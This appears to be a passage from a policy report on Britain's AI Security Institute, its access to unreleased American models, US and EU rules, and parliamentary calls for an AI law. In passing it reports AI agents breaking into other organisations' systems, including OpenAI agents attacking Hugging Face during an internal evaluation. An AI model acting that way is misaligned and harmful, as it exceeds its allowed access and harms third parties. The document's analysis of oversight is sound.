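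Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reports that Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, agreed that AI posed risks to national security and said it could also help to keep the country safer. He pointed out that he had given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table. The Cabinet Office told journalists that AISI had tested a different model, OpenAI's most powerful, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release "only last week". This showed that AISI had not lost all its access, but it did not explain what had happened with Anthropic.

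AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a fuller answer in a letter that month to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He said AISI was in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic and had long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers. In another passage, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, he said AISI's "trusted relationships" had let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry.

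De Zoete's letter documented the lack of access but did not say whether Anthropic or the American government had made the decision. His argument about industry-wide jumps is reasonable up to a point, since a body with limited staff cannot test everything, and AISI may have learned a lot from Astra about what the best models could do. But models with similar capabilities can have different safeguards and fail in different ways, so ministers could not learn from a test of OpenAI's model how Anthropic's would behave.

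### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Burnham was in New York that day, meeting Donald Trump and promoting AISI at the United Nations as a body that could lead on AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them.

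Politico attributed the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. It cited two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the official's justification, "because they're American companies", and description of this as "our policy with every new frontier model".

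A British official, also unnamed, confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose article appeared in Business Standard. That makes three anonymous sources, including an official from each government, which is strong evidence that the request was made. No company confirmed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the White House either declined to comment or did not reply. On the record, the British government said only that AISI "continues to work closely" with the American government and with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

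Some coverage went further than this evidence. Kelly wrote that AISI "won't be granted access" to the new models and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Politico had reported a request, and its evidence that Anthropic was complying was Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later stated as fact that the request had led Anthropic to withhold that model. This is plausible, and some British officials suspected it, but none of the named people or companies has confirmed it.

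The official's claim about "every new frontier model" also appears to conflict with AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. American agencies may have already finished with Astra when AISI received it, or the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official suggested. Bloomberg described the request as a change in American policy.

The security argument for going first has some merit. If a model that can find unknown software weaknesses leaked from a foreign agency before anyone had fixed those weaknesses, it could expose American systems. But AISI had been testing unreleased models for more than two years, and British hospitals and businesses would face the same attacks as American ones.

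The White House had in principle asked only for a delay, but developers release models on tight schedules. If an American review ended shortly before a launch, AISI would have no time to do its own. It could test the model after the launch, but any warning would then come too late to change the release.

### The reversal of October 2026

The request reportedly lasted less than three weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* wrote that the Trump administration had dropped the request, and that American developers could again give AISI early access to models. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), attributed the news to the *Telegraph* and said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded.

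Narayan spoke at Imperial College London the next day. He said the government had spent recent weeks working with the United States and the developers to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks took place at the United Nations and at Dumfries House in Scotland, where King Charles had hosted AI developers. He added that AISI was "now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

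By using the word "retain", Narayan could announce a success without saying that Britain had lost anything. The *Telegraph* credited his lobbying with the change, while he gave some of the credit to the King's gathering, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It is on the record that ministers sought access and that AISI was testing a new model, but the claim that the White House had withdrawn a request depends on the *Telegraph* and on later reports that treated it as settled.

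AISI's work on Gemini 4 Argon also does not fully show whether the problem was over, because Google made the model and Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the request. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, Google had so far limited Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts, so AISI was working on it before the general public could use it. That access is useful, but it does not establish that AISI had since received Mythos 5.1, or that it would see the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic in time. Muncaster (2026) wrote in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that AISI had "resumed" testing frontier models, although nobody had shown that it ever stopped.

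Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest generation, but said a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Whose permission AISI needed

By 2026, to test an American developer's models, AISI needed the US government not to object, as well as the developer's consent. In 2023, in their summary of the Bletchley testing session, ministers had partly accepted that each country would oversee its own developers. Meta relied on much the same idea in April 2024, and in 2026 a White House official stated it as US government policy.

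Developers based in Britain did not always give AISI access either. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, reportedly cooperated before any of its rivals, but then released Gemini 2.5 Pro before AISI had seen it. Both decisions were the company's own, and no British official could have overruled its decision to release the model.

AISI had some bargaining power with developers because its staff could find weaknesses the companies wanted to fix, and working well with a respected tester helped the companies' reputations. This may explain why access recovered after each setback. Such bargaining power is less useful against a foreign government's order than against a developer's reluctance, because a company that values AISI's help must still obey the law of the country where it operates. Ministers could respond to Washington only by lobbying, which seems to have worked in October 2026 but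 might fail under a different minister or after a worse incident.

Narayan acknowledged this dependence in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, saying that companies abroad develop much of the technology on which Britain's economy and national security will depend. He said that if the state could not exercise "meaningful control" over that technology, neither could the people it represents. The measures he announced that day did little about AISI's access. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said they contained "no obligation on AI developers" and no new regulatory power or timetable.

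LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that Byrne's committee planned to question the companies on 13 October, including on whether they should have to submit models for independent testing. At the hearing, Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would treat a warning from AISI or the intelligence agencies as a top priority, and could pause training or cancel a release. Lord Booth Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if one of those bodies produced convincing evidence of danger. TVN24's Polish report, *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, notes that both men added the caveat that a developer cannot always switch off a model that another company runs on its own computers.

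These assurances were firmer than anything in the published Bletchley statement, but they would help only if somebody found the danger first. AISI could hardly do that with a model it had never received, and the intelligence agencies might learn of a problem only after someone had exploited it.

At the end of November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he asked developers to be transparent in the meantime and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, which they could decline.

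## How the United States, the European Union and other governments responded

No foreign government seems to have publicly criticised Britain for hosting the Bletchley summit without an AI law. Kamala Harris, the most senior American guest, thanked Sunak for his "great leadership in bringing us all together" in *Remarks by Vice President Harris in Press Gaggle* (2023). But she was praising him for organising a meeting, which is weak evidence of what the US government thought of British regulation.

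Other governments' policies are a better guide to whether they agreed with Sunak than their lack of criticism, since guests rarely criticise their host. By the end of 2023 the United States had ordered the largest developers to report to the government and the European Union had agreed a law on general-purpose models, while Britain still relied on developers' promises.

### Harris's speech in London

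Vice President Harris gave her main speech at the US embassy on 1 November, the first day of the summit, and went to Bletchley the next day. Six days earlier, Sunak had said that Britain would not "rush to regulate". In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris wanted legislators to act "swiftly". She called the voluntary commitments that American companies had made to the White House "an initial step". She said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies had put profit ahead of their customers, public safety and democracy. She also rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation.

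Harris was mostly talking about American companies and the US Congress, which, like Parliament, had passed no general AI law. She did not mention British policy, so her remarks were probably not a rebuke to Sunak. Both governments expected to need legislation eventually but disagreed about how soon.

Harris also took a broader view of AI safety than the one Sunak had stressed. She accepted that AI could help people make biological weapons, but asked whether it was not "existential" for an elderly man to lose his health cover because of a faulty algorithm. The summit did cover such harms to some extent. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records an example that Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave MPs a week later. Officials had shown guests that a model gave less ambitious advice to users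 who seemed to be working class. Clifford said that countries still disagreed about whether such problems counted as safety issues.

The United States was also claiming to lead on AI. Before Vice President Harris travelled to London, Allen (2023) said in *Statement by Press Secretary Kirsten Allen* that the trip would advance the administration's "global leadership" on AI. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) described the measures she brought to London as a demonstration of that leadership. Harris said in her speech that American domestic policies would "serve as a model for global policy". The Washington Times (2023) went a little further, paraphrasing her as declaring that the administration would lead in setting international rules, though this was close to what her own officials had written.

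### The American order on large training runs

On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can bind companies only if Congress has given the president the power to do so. To impose the order's main duty on developers, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

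Under section 4.2, the Commerce Department had to require reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, powerful models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The companies would have to report:

- their training plans, and how they were protecting the training from theft and sabotage;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they kept them secure;
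- the results of tests in which people tried to draw out dangerous behaviour.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty would cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, several times the usual estimate for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower, because a much smaller specialised model might still help someone design a pathogen.

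Biden relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, for two other parts of the section, which dealt with foreigners who rented American computing power. The act lets a president control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Biden cited it in his letter to Congress, printed with *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

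Much of the rest of the order gave agencies tasks with deadlines. According to the Federal Register (2023), the Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to assess whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also had to recommend ways to oversee AI models that might do so, including possible requirements for safety tests. Agencies that funded biology research had to require grant-holders to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed a screening framework. Screening would have made a biological attack harder whether or not the attacker used AI.

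In Britain, a developer whose own tests suggested that its new model could help someone make a biological weapon could keep the results to itself. The US executive order would have required an American developer to give those results to the government if its model was large enough. The government could not have used the order to stop the release, but officials would have known about the danger. British ministers had suggested similar statutory reporting in the March white paper but had not pursued it.

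Donald Trump revoked the order, and with it the duty, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it took effect (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The American policy was stronger than the British one but less durable, since AISI, which was also created without new legislation, survived Britain's change of government.

In June 2026 Trump adopted something closer to the British arrangement. His Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), required agencies to design a voluntary scheme for testing models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models qualified. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before they released the model to "other trusted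 partners". Trump ruled out using the order to create any compulsory licence or approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order as an expansion of voluntary national security oversight.

The American scheme was narrower than AISI's work but clearer about timing, since Britain had never published a standard testing period. It also gave American agencies first access to models. The order did not mention foreign testing bodies, but the White House applied a similar priority that September when it asked developers to withhold models from AISI until American agencies had tested them.

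### The European Union's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The European Parliament and national governments spent much of 2023 arguing about how it should cover general-purpose models. About two weeks after Bletchley, France, Germany and Italy circulated a proposal to leave developers to follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. This was close to Sunak's position. On 8 December, negotiators instead agreed to put binding duties on developers.

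Anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market has to keep technical documents about it, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models can escape some of these duties. The Act adds stricter rules for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of Biden's main threshold. Developers of these models must:

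- notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will;
- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the serious risks it could create across the EU;
- report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

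The EU's AI Act applies wherever the developer is based, so an American company that wants European customers has to follow it. In February 2024, British ministers were still assessing whether a law of their own would also need to cover developers based abroad.

The Act's timetable also supports part of the British case for voluntary testing. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models more than five years after it proposed the Act, while AISI began testing unreleased models within three months of its launch. If Britain had waited for a comparable law before building a testing team, it would have learned much less in 2024 and 2025. But the Act also covers many other uses of AI, so a British bill on frontier models alone might have taken less time.

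| Arrangement | In effect | Reporting to government | Government testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| British agreements with developers | Since 2023 | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| US Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 to January 2025 | Compulsory for the largest models | Voluntary |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Since June 2026 | Voluntary | Voluntary, for up to 30 days |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Compulsory | The Commission can require it |

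The sharpest criticism from Brussels came from outside the EU's institutions. Policy analysts Georg Riekeles of the European Policy Centre and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute argued that Sunak's plan had "no teeth". They were right about the government's power over developers. When Labour MP Dawn Butler pressed Clifford at the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about the testing agreement, he conceded that companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he thought they had joined in good faith. He also told her that the companies had agreed in the published statement to provide access, but the statement does not say this.

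AISI tested several important models even though it had no power to demand access to them, so "no teeth" is an incomplete description of what Britain achieved. The European Commission gained access to the same developers later, but it did not depend on their goodwill.

### Why China signed and what it stayed out of

China's attendance is the best evidence that Britain could bring rivals together. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Bletchley Declaration was the first shared statement of what frontier AI is and the risks it poses. He called China's presence "a huge step forward" for international governance, and acknowledged that Britain had to keep the text fairly general to get everyone to agree.

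Reporters had noticed that China was missing from the testing agreement, and the Conservative MP Aaron Bell asked whether it had refused to sign. Clifford said there had been no disagreement. Britain had always planned two sessions for the second day. Donelan chaired one for ministers from all the countries, including China, and Sunak chaired the other, on testing, for "like-minded" governments and the companies.

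Clifford said China was left out because Western and Chinese AI companies did not serve each other's markets, and because testing a model for national security risks requires governments that already cooperate on security. His account is plausible, although he had an obvious interest in playing down any quarrel.

When China signed the summit declaration, it already regulated AI companies more than Britain did. In August 2023 it had brought in rules for public chatbots and similar services, including security assessments for some of them. Clifford, who said he was not an expert on Chinese law, described China's rules as "much more stringent than anything we have in the west", partly because the state controls speech. China's signature was a diplomatic success for Sunak, but the declaration committed China to very little, and signing it was not evidence that the Chinese government approved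 of the white paper.

### The summits after Bletchley

Britain also persuaded other countries to keep meeting. South Korea agreed to co-host a second summit six months later, and France agreed to hold the third. Clifford thought the short interval was "a bit of a coup", because new models were due in 2024 and United Nations processes tend to be slow. He told the MPs that governments could use these meetings to check how well testing before release was working.

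The scientific report that countries agreed at Bletchley to support also lasted. Clifford compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Each country would nominate experts, mostly academics without large commercial interests, and a small secretariat would help Yoshua Bengio put their findings together. The group published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. Readers could use these to learn what researchers agreed on, whatever their governments thought about regulation.

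Britain started the series of summits but had less control over what they were about, because each host chose its own agenda. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. There the American vice-president, JD Vance, said that he had not come "to talk about AI safety", according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025). Britain had collected signatures for a declaration at Bletchley fifteen months earlier, but it and the United States both declined to sign the one in France. The British government said it had concerns about "global governance" and national security.

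When the government renamed AISI that same week, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 Clifford had told MPs that unacceptable bias was "a safety risk". Meyer inferred that Britain was falling into step with Trump, though the British government did not say so. He also thought AISI no longer seemed to be looking at the danger of losing control of AI, but that turned out to be wrong, or at least temporary. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that AISI wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to "oversee and control them".

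### Who copied the testing institute

Other governments quickly set up bodies like AISI. Harris announced the American one in her London speech on 1 November 2023, six days after Sunak announced the British institute and the day before it formally launched. She said the American institute would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use", and did not credit Britain with the idea. Her officials must have begun planning before Sunak's speech, though they may well have been watching the British taskforce, which had been working since the summer.

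Japan set up an AI safety institute in February 2024. Singapore designated one that year, and South Korea and Canada launched theirs in November. The EU opened an AI Office inside the European Commission. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, and in November many of the new bodies met in San Francisco to launch an international network.

It is unclear how much of this would have happened without Britain, because ChatGPT had alarmed many governments and testing models is an obvious response. But Britain had a team and a budget before the others, and most of the newer bodies used the name Britain had chosen. Emran Mian, a senior official at the technology department, told MPs in November 2023 that Britain was "probably a good bit ahead of a lot of peer countries". He was assessing his own government's work, but other countries had little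 to show at the time. In September 2026, Bloomberg still described AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Business Standard.

Some of the foreign bodies differed from AISI. The EU's AI Office helps to enforce the AI Act, so it can both examine a model and begin action against its developer, whereas AISI can only examine models. The EU therefore adopted the idea of public expertise in frontier models but did not follow Britain in separating it from regulation.

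### Who copied the regulatory model

There is less evidence for Britain's claim to lead through "pragmatic regulation". If other countries had admired its restraint as much as the white paper suggested, one might expect some of them to have adopted its principles, or its plan for existing regulators to apply them. None of the main participants at Bletchley is known to have said it was copying this model.

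South Korea, which co-hosted the second summit, passed a general AI law in December 2024 that took effect in January 2026. Japan passed a much lighter law in 2025, which encourages AI development and relies on companies' cooperation rather than fines. Australia's approach came closest to Britain's. Its government considered compulsory safeguards for risky uses of AI, but decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws and regulators and to set up a safety institute.

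Australia's choice looks a lot like the British combination, but that doesn't prove Britain inspired it. Governments that fear losing investment often choose light regulation independently. Japan had favoured voluntary guidelines on AI before 2023, and the British principles came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Trump's order of June 2026 relies on voluntary testing, as British policy does, but he justified it by attacking "overly burdensome regulation" and did not present it as a British idea.

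### Burnham's offer to be an "honest broker"

In September 2023 the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain was "determined to be in the vanguard" of the international response to AI, according to AP's *Britain uses UN speech*. Three years later, Andy Burnham made a somewhat different claim at the same event. He wanted Britain to lead by bringing the powers that build AI to an agreement.

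"I think we can be an honest broker," Burnham told reporters on his way to New York, according to Eastern Eye's *Burnham eyes UK leadership on AI ahead of first Trump meeting*. He thought Britain was "uniquely placed" because of its close ties to the United States, its improving relationship with the EU and its "decent relations" with China and India. He also expected that he and Trump could agree on AI. In his speech to the General Assembly he proposed "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, which Britain would pursue through its 2027 presidency of the G20.

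A few hours before Burnham spoke, Trump told the assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Some coverage presented this as a reply to Burnham. That is uncertain because Trump spoke first, although Burnham had already described his plan to journalists. Either way, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, had rejected the general idea before Burnham formally proposed it. The White House's request that developers withhold models from AISI became public within days.

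Other governments were more willing to agree rules, but many of them were working with Norway and Finland rather than Britain. The two countries led an initiative on global rules supported by more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. Burnham welcomed it and said the G20 plan would bring such efforts together, but did not sign up. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, told LBC that these countries were Britain's "natural allies" and that Burnham should have joined them. He thought AISI's special access to American models was partly why the government wanted to stay "in lock step with the United States".

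Jones was inferring the government's motives, which ministers did not confirm. If he was right, the testing that had given Britain its standing also limited its influence as a broker, because Britain would find it hard to push one side towards rules it disliked while needing that side's permission to see the models. Governments without a large testing body could still use AISI's findings, and Burnham later promised to open its expertise to them.

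Burnham set out his plan more fully on 30 November, when he told senior MPs that he wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to 10 Downing Street, it would have four aims: people should be able to understand and control AI systems, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good. AISI would publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to The Straits Times, Burnham hoped for agreement at the leaders' summit in November 2027 but accepted that the world could not wait that long to act.

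Asked about a British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first and gave no timetable for a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). After the Bletchley summit, Sunak's ministers had told Parliament that strong domestic rules would underpin their international agreements. Burnham was now making the domestic rules wait for an international agreement, which Trump could block because the G20 works by consensus.

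## The legislation Parliament's committees asked for and what it could have changed

Between August 2023 and November 2026, four parliamentary committees published five reports urging ministers to go beyond their existing approach to AI. One report asked for a narrow bill in the next session of Parliament, another for compulsory safety tests, and the most recent for a regulator that could stop a company from releasing a model. Neither Sunak's government nor the Labour governments that followed it had introduced a bill on frontier models by the end of November 2026.

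### A narrow bill in 2023

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published an interim report on AI governance on 31 August 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. It broadly agreed with ministers that existing regulators should oversee AI, but wanted a narrow AI bill in that November's King's Speech. Ministers had already said they expected to introduce a duty on regulators to have due regard to the white paper's principles, and this was the obvious provision to include in the bill.

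The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was mainly worried about timing. An election was likely in 2024, so a bill that missed the coming session would probably have to wait for a new Parliament. The committee warned that the European Union and the United States could set the rules in the meantime, and compared this to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which was hard for others to depart from once it was established.

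The King's Speech on 7 November contained no AI bill. A week later, Camrose told the Lords that the government was not against legislation but wanted to understand the technology first. The committee's warning was about half right. The EU agreed its AI Act that December, and companies that want European customers have to follow it, but Trump revoked the American reporting rules in January 2025.

A bill limited to the duty would have done little about frontier models, because no existing regulator was responsible for them. But MPs and peers could have amended it, and some would surely have tried to add obligations on developers.

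### Compulsory tests for high-risk models

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported on large language models in early February 2024, a few days before ministers responded to the white paper consultation. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the peers thought government policy had become too focused on "a narrow view of AI safety". They called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and worried more about cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation. They also feared Britain would come to depend on foreign companies for a critical technology.

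Even so, these peers wanted compulsory safety tests for high-risk models. They thought a catastrophe was less likely than the nearer risks but could not rule it out, partly because dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and nobody had good early warning indicators. Even if human extinction is very unlikely, it is worth requiring a test of whether a model helps criminals break into computers. Sunak, who had warned the public that humanity might lose control of AI, was relying on voluntary tests.

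The committee also warned about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024) described a race between developers that release their models openly and those that keep them closed, with each side wanting rules that favoured it. The peers asked ministers to make competition an explicit aim of AI policy.

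That concern affects the design of compulsory tests, because a large developer can absorb their cost more easily than a start-up can. When the Lords debated the report that November, a speaker from the committee stressed that tests should be proportionate and not exclude smaller companies or limit open-source development. Members had visited San Francisco, where both large companies and start-ups raised concerns about California's attempt to regulate frontier models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2024).

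In their consultation response, ministers moved partly towards the committee's position. They accepted that developers of the most powerful models might need binding duties, but they set no date and left testing voluntary.

### Naming companies that refused

The Commons committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, six days after Sunak called a general election. The MPs had found that AISI could not get access to some developers' models for pre-release testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, they asked the next government to identify the developers that had refused access "in contravention of the agreement" at Bletchley.

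Greg Clark, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, said the summit had "resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models" to AISI. The committee took Sunak's account at face value. The statement published at Bletchley contains no such promise, so a company the government named could have replied that it had not broken one.

Still, naming companies needed no Act of Parliament, and ministers could have started straight away with a list of models, dates and whether AISI had received each model. The list would have settled much of the argument over Politico's report. But AISI would have had to publish information it normally kept confidential about companies whose goodwill it needed, and a company with few British customers might not have minded being on the list.

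The MPs were more patient about legislation than they had been in 2023. They wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators and voluntary commitments proved insufficient, and to explain what would trigger that decision. They argued in *Governance of AI* that AI would deliver its benefits only if the government could secure the public's trust. They also thought the £10 million for regulators was too little, particularly compared with the leading developers' British revenues. Sunak's government left office before it had to reply.

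### Labour's promise and public opinion

In February 2024 Peter Kyle had already promised that a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing agreement with a statutory code requiring developers to share their safety test results. Officials would have learned what the companies had found, but the companies would still have been marking their "own homework", as Sunak had put it, unless someone else could repeat the tests.

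Labour's election manifesto that June promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won, Kyle became technology secretary, and the King's Speech in July made a similar commitment. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough 2026), confirms that the government had still not introduced this law in October 2026. Ministers gained powers under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but had not used them.

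LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which supported a bill, blamed the delay on "competing priorities". That explanation is more charitable to the government than some others, but it is consistent with the government never having publicly abandoned its promise.

Polls suggest the public wanted binding rules. In a 2025 survey of about 3,500 people by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. In the same survey, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

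Questions like these are easy to agree with because they mention no drawbacks. People might feel differently if a regulator delayed a chatbot they used every day. The survey therefore suggests that ministers were not under public pressure to hold back from legislating, but it is weaker evidence that voters would have backed any particular bill.

### The 2026 committee and its ten gaps

In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI bill after several incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It wanted one independent statutory body to oversee AI companies, with power to impose sanctions. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports the committee's finding that regulators could neither test AI systems before release nor block the release of one that posed an unacceptable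 risk. The committee also wanted to ban some uses, such as subliminal techniques.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, focused more on frontier models. On 13 October it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain the safety concerns that had led them to leave. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, as it recounted in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Seven of the committee's eleven members were from the governing party.

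In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the committee identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

1. Ministers have not defined which harms and levels of risk are unacceptable.
2. No public body has a statutory power to gain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
4. Controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies are insufficient.
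5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before they release a model.
6. Developers do not have to report incidents.
7. No authority has the power to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are insufficient for releases that nobody can reverse.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate routes to redress, and liability is unclear.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

To close the fourth gap, the MPs wanted safeguards to apply during a model's development as well as before its launch. At the time of the Bletchley summit in 2023, ministers wanted to test models before the public could use them. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the machine learning company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and a check just before launch would have come too late to prevent that.

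The eighth gap concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can correct or withdraw a faulty model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. The committee noted that Chinese developers were producing more open-weight models, and that the models' low cost would probably speed their adoption around the world.

The MPs asked for a new regulator and for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers would have to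 submit a system for reassessment after a material change to its capabilities, safeguards or use. That would address companies giving testers one version of a model and releasing another.

The committee wanted to keep AISI separate from the regulator. The LabourList contributor had argued that AISI should become the regulator because it already had the expertise. The contributor had a point, because two bodies would compete for the few people who understand frontier models. But a developer that has found something alarming may speak more freely to AISI's scientists if they have no power to fine it.

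That advantage depends on which findings AISI passes to the regulator. If it reports every worrying result, companies will soon treat its researchers as inspectors, but if it holds some back, the regulator may lack the evidence it needs. The law would have to specify which findings AISI must report, for example any that cross a limit set by ministers, and leave the rest as confidential advice.

The committee also acknowledged a difficulty that ministers had raised since 2023. It wrote in paragraph 3 of the report that the companies behind most of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". A British regulator cannot order a company in California to stop a training run there, but it could forbid the company to sell the resulting model in Britain. If such companies were entirely out of reach, that would undermine much of the rest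 of the report.

### What three kinds of law would compel

The proposals since 2023 fall into three broad designs, which differ in whom they bind.

| Design | Who has to act | What they must do | What happens if a developer refuses a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have due regard | Existing regulators | Take the white paper's principles into account | Nothing |
| Access right for AISI | Developers | Hand over models and information for testing | A penalty, but the model can still go on sale |
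| Regulator with power to stop a release | Developers | Submit evidence and obey orders to delay, restrict or withdraw a model | The regulator can keep the model off the British market |

In the earlier example of a developer whose own tests suggest that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon, the duty to have due regard would require existing regulators to consider the safety principle but would give them no new power to see the test results.

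An access right would let AISI demand the test results and the model, and run its own tests. A well-drafted right would also cover the version without safeguards, set a minimum testing time and require developers to tell AISI about a model in advance, since AISI cannot ask for a model it does not know exists. Ministers would then learn of the danger before launch, but they could stop the launch only by persuading the company.

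A regulator with the power to stop a release could order the company to wait until it had fixed the problem. This is the most effective of the three powers and the hardest to use well. Testers can sometimes show that a model is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe, so the regulator would have to decide how much doubt to accept. If it was too cautious, it would deprive people of useful products, and if it was too lenient, the public might take its silence as approval. Companies would also want to appeal, and the courts would need to rule quickly enough for the decision to matter.

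Labour's promise of February 2024 was a weaker version of the access right, because it covered test results rather than the model itself. The Lords committee's compulsory tests could have amounted to either the access right or the power to stop a release, depending on what the law required when a model failed.

### The Online Safety Act as a precedent

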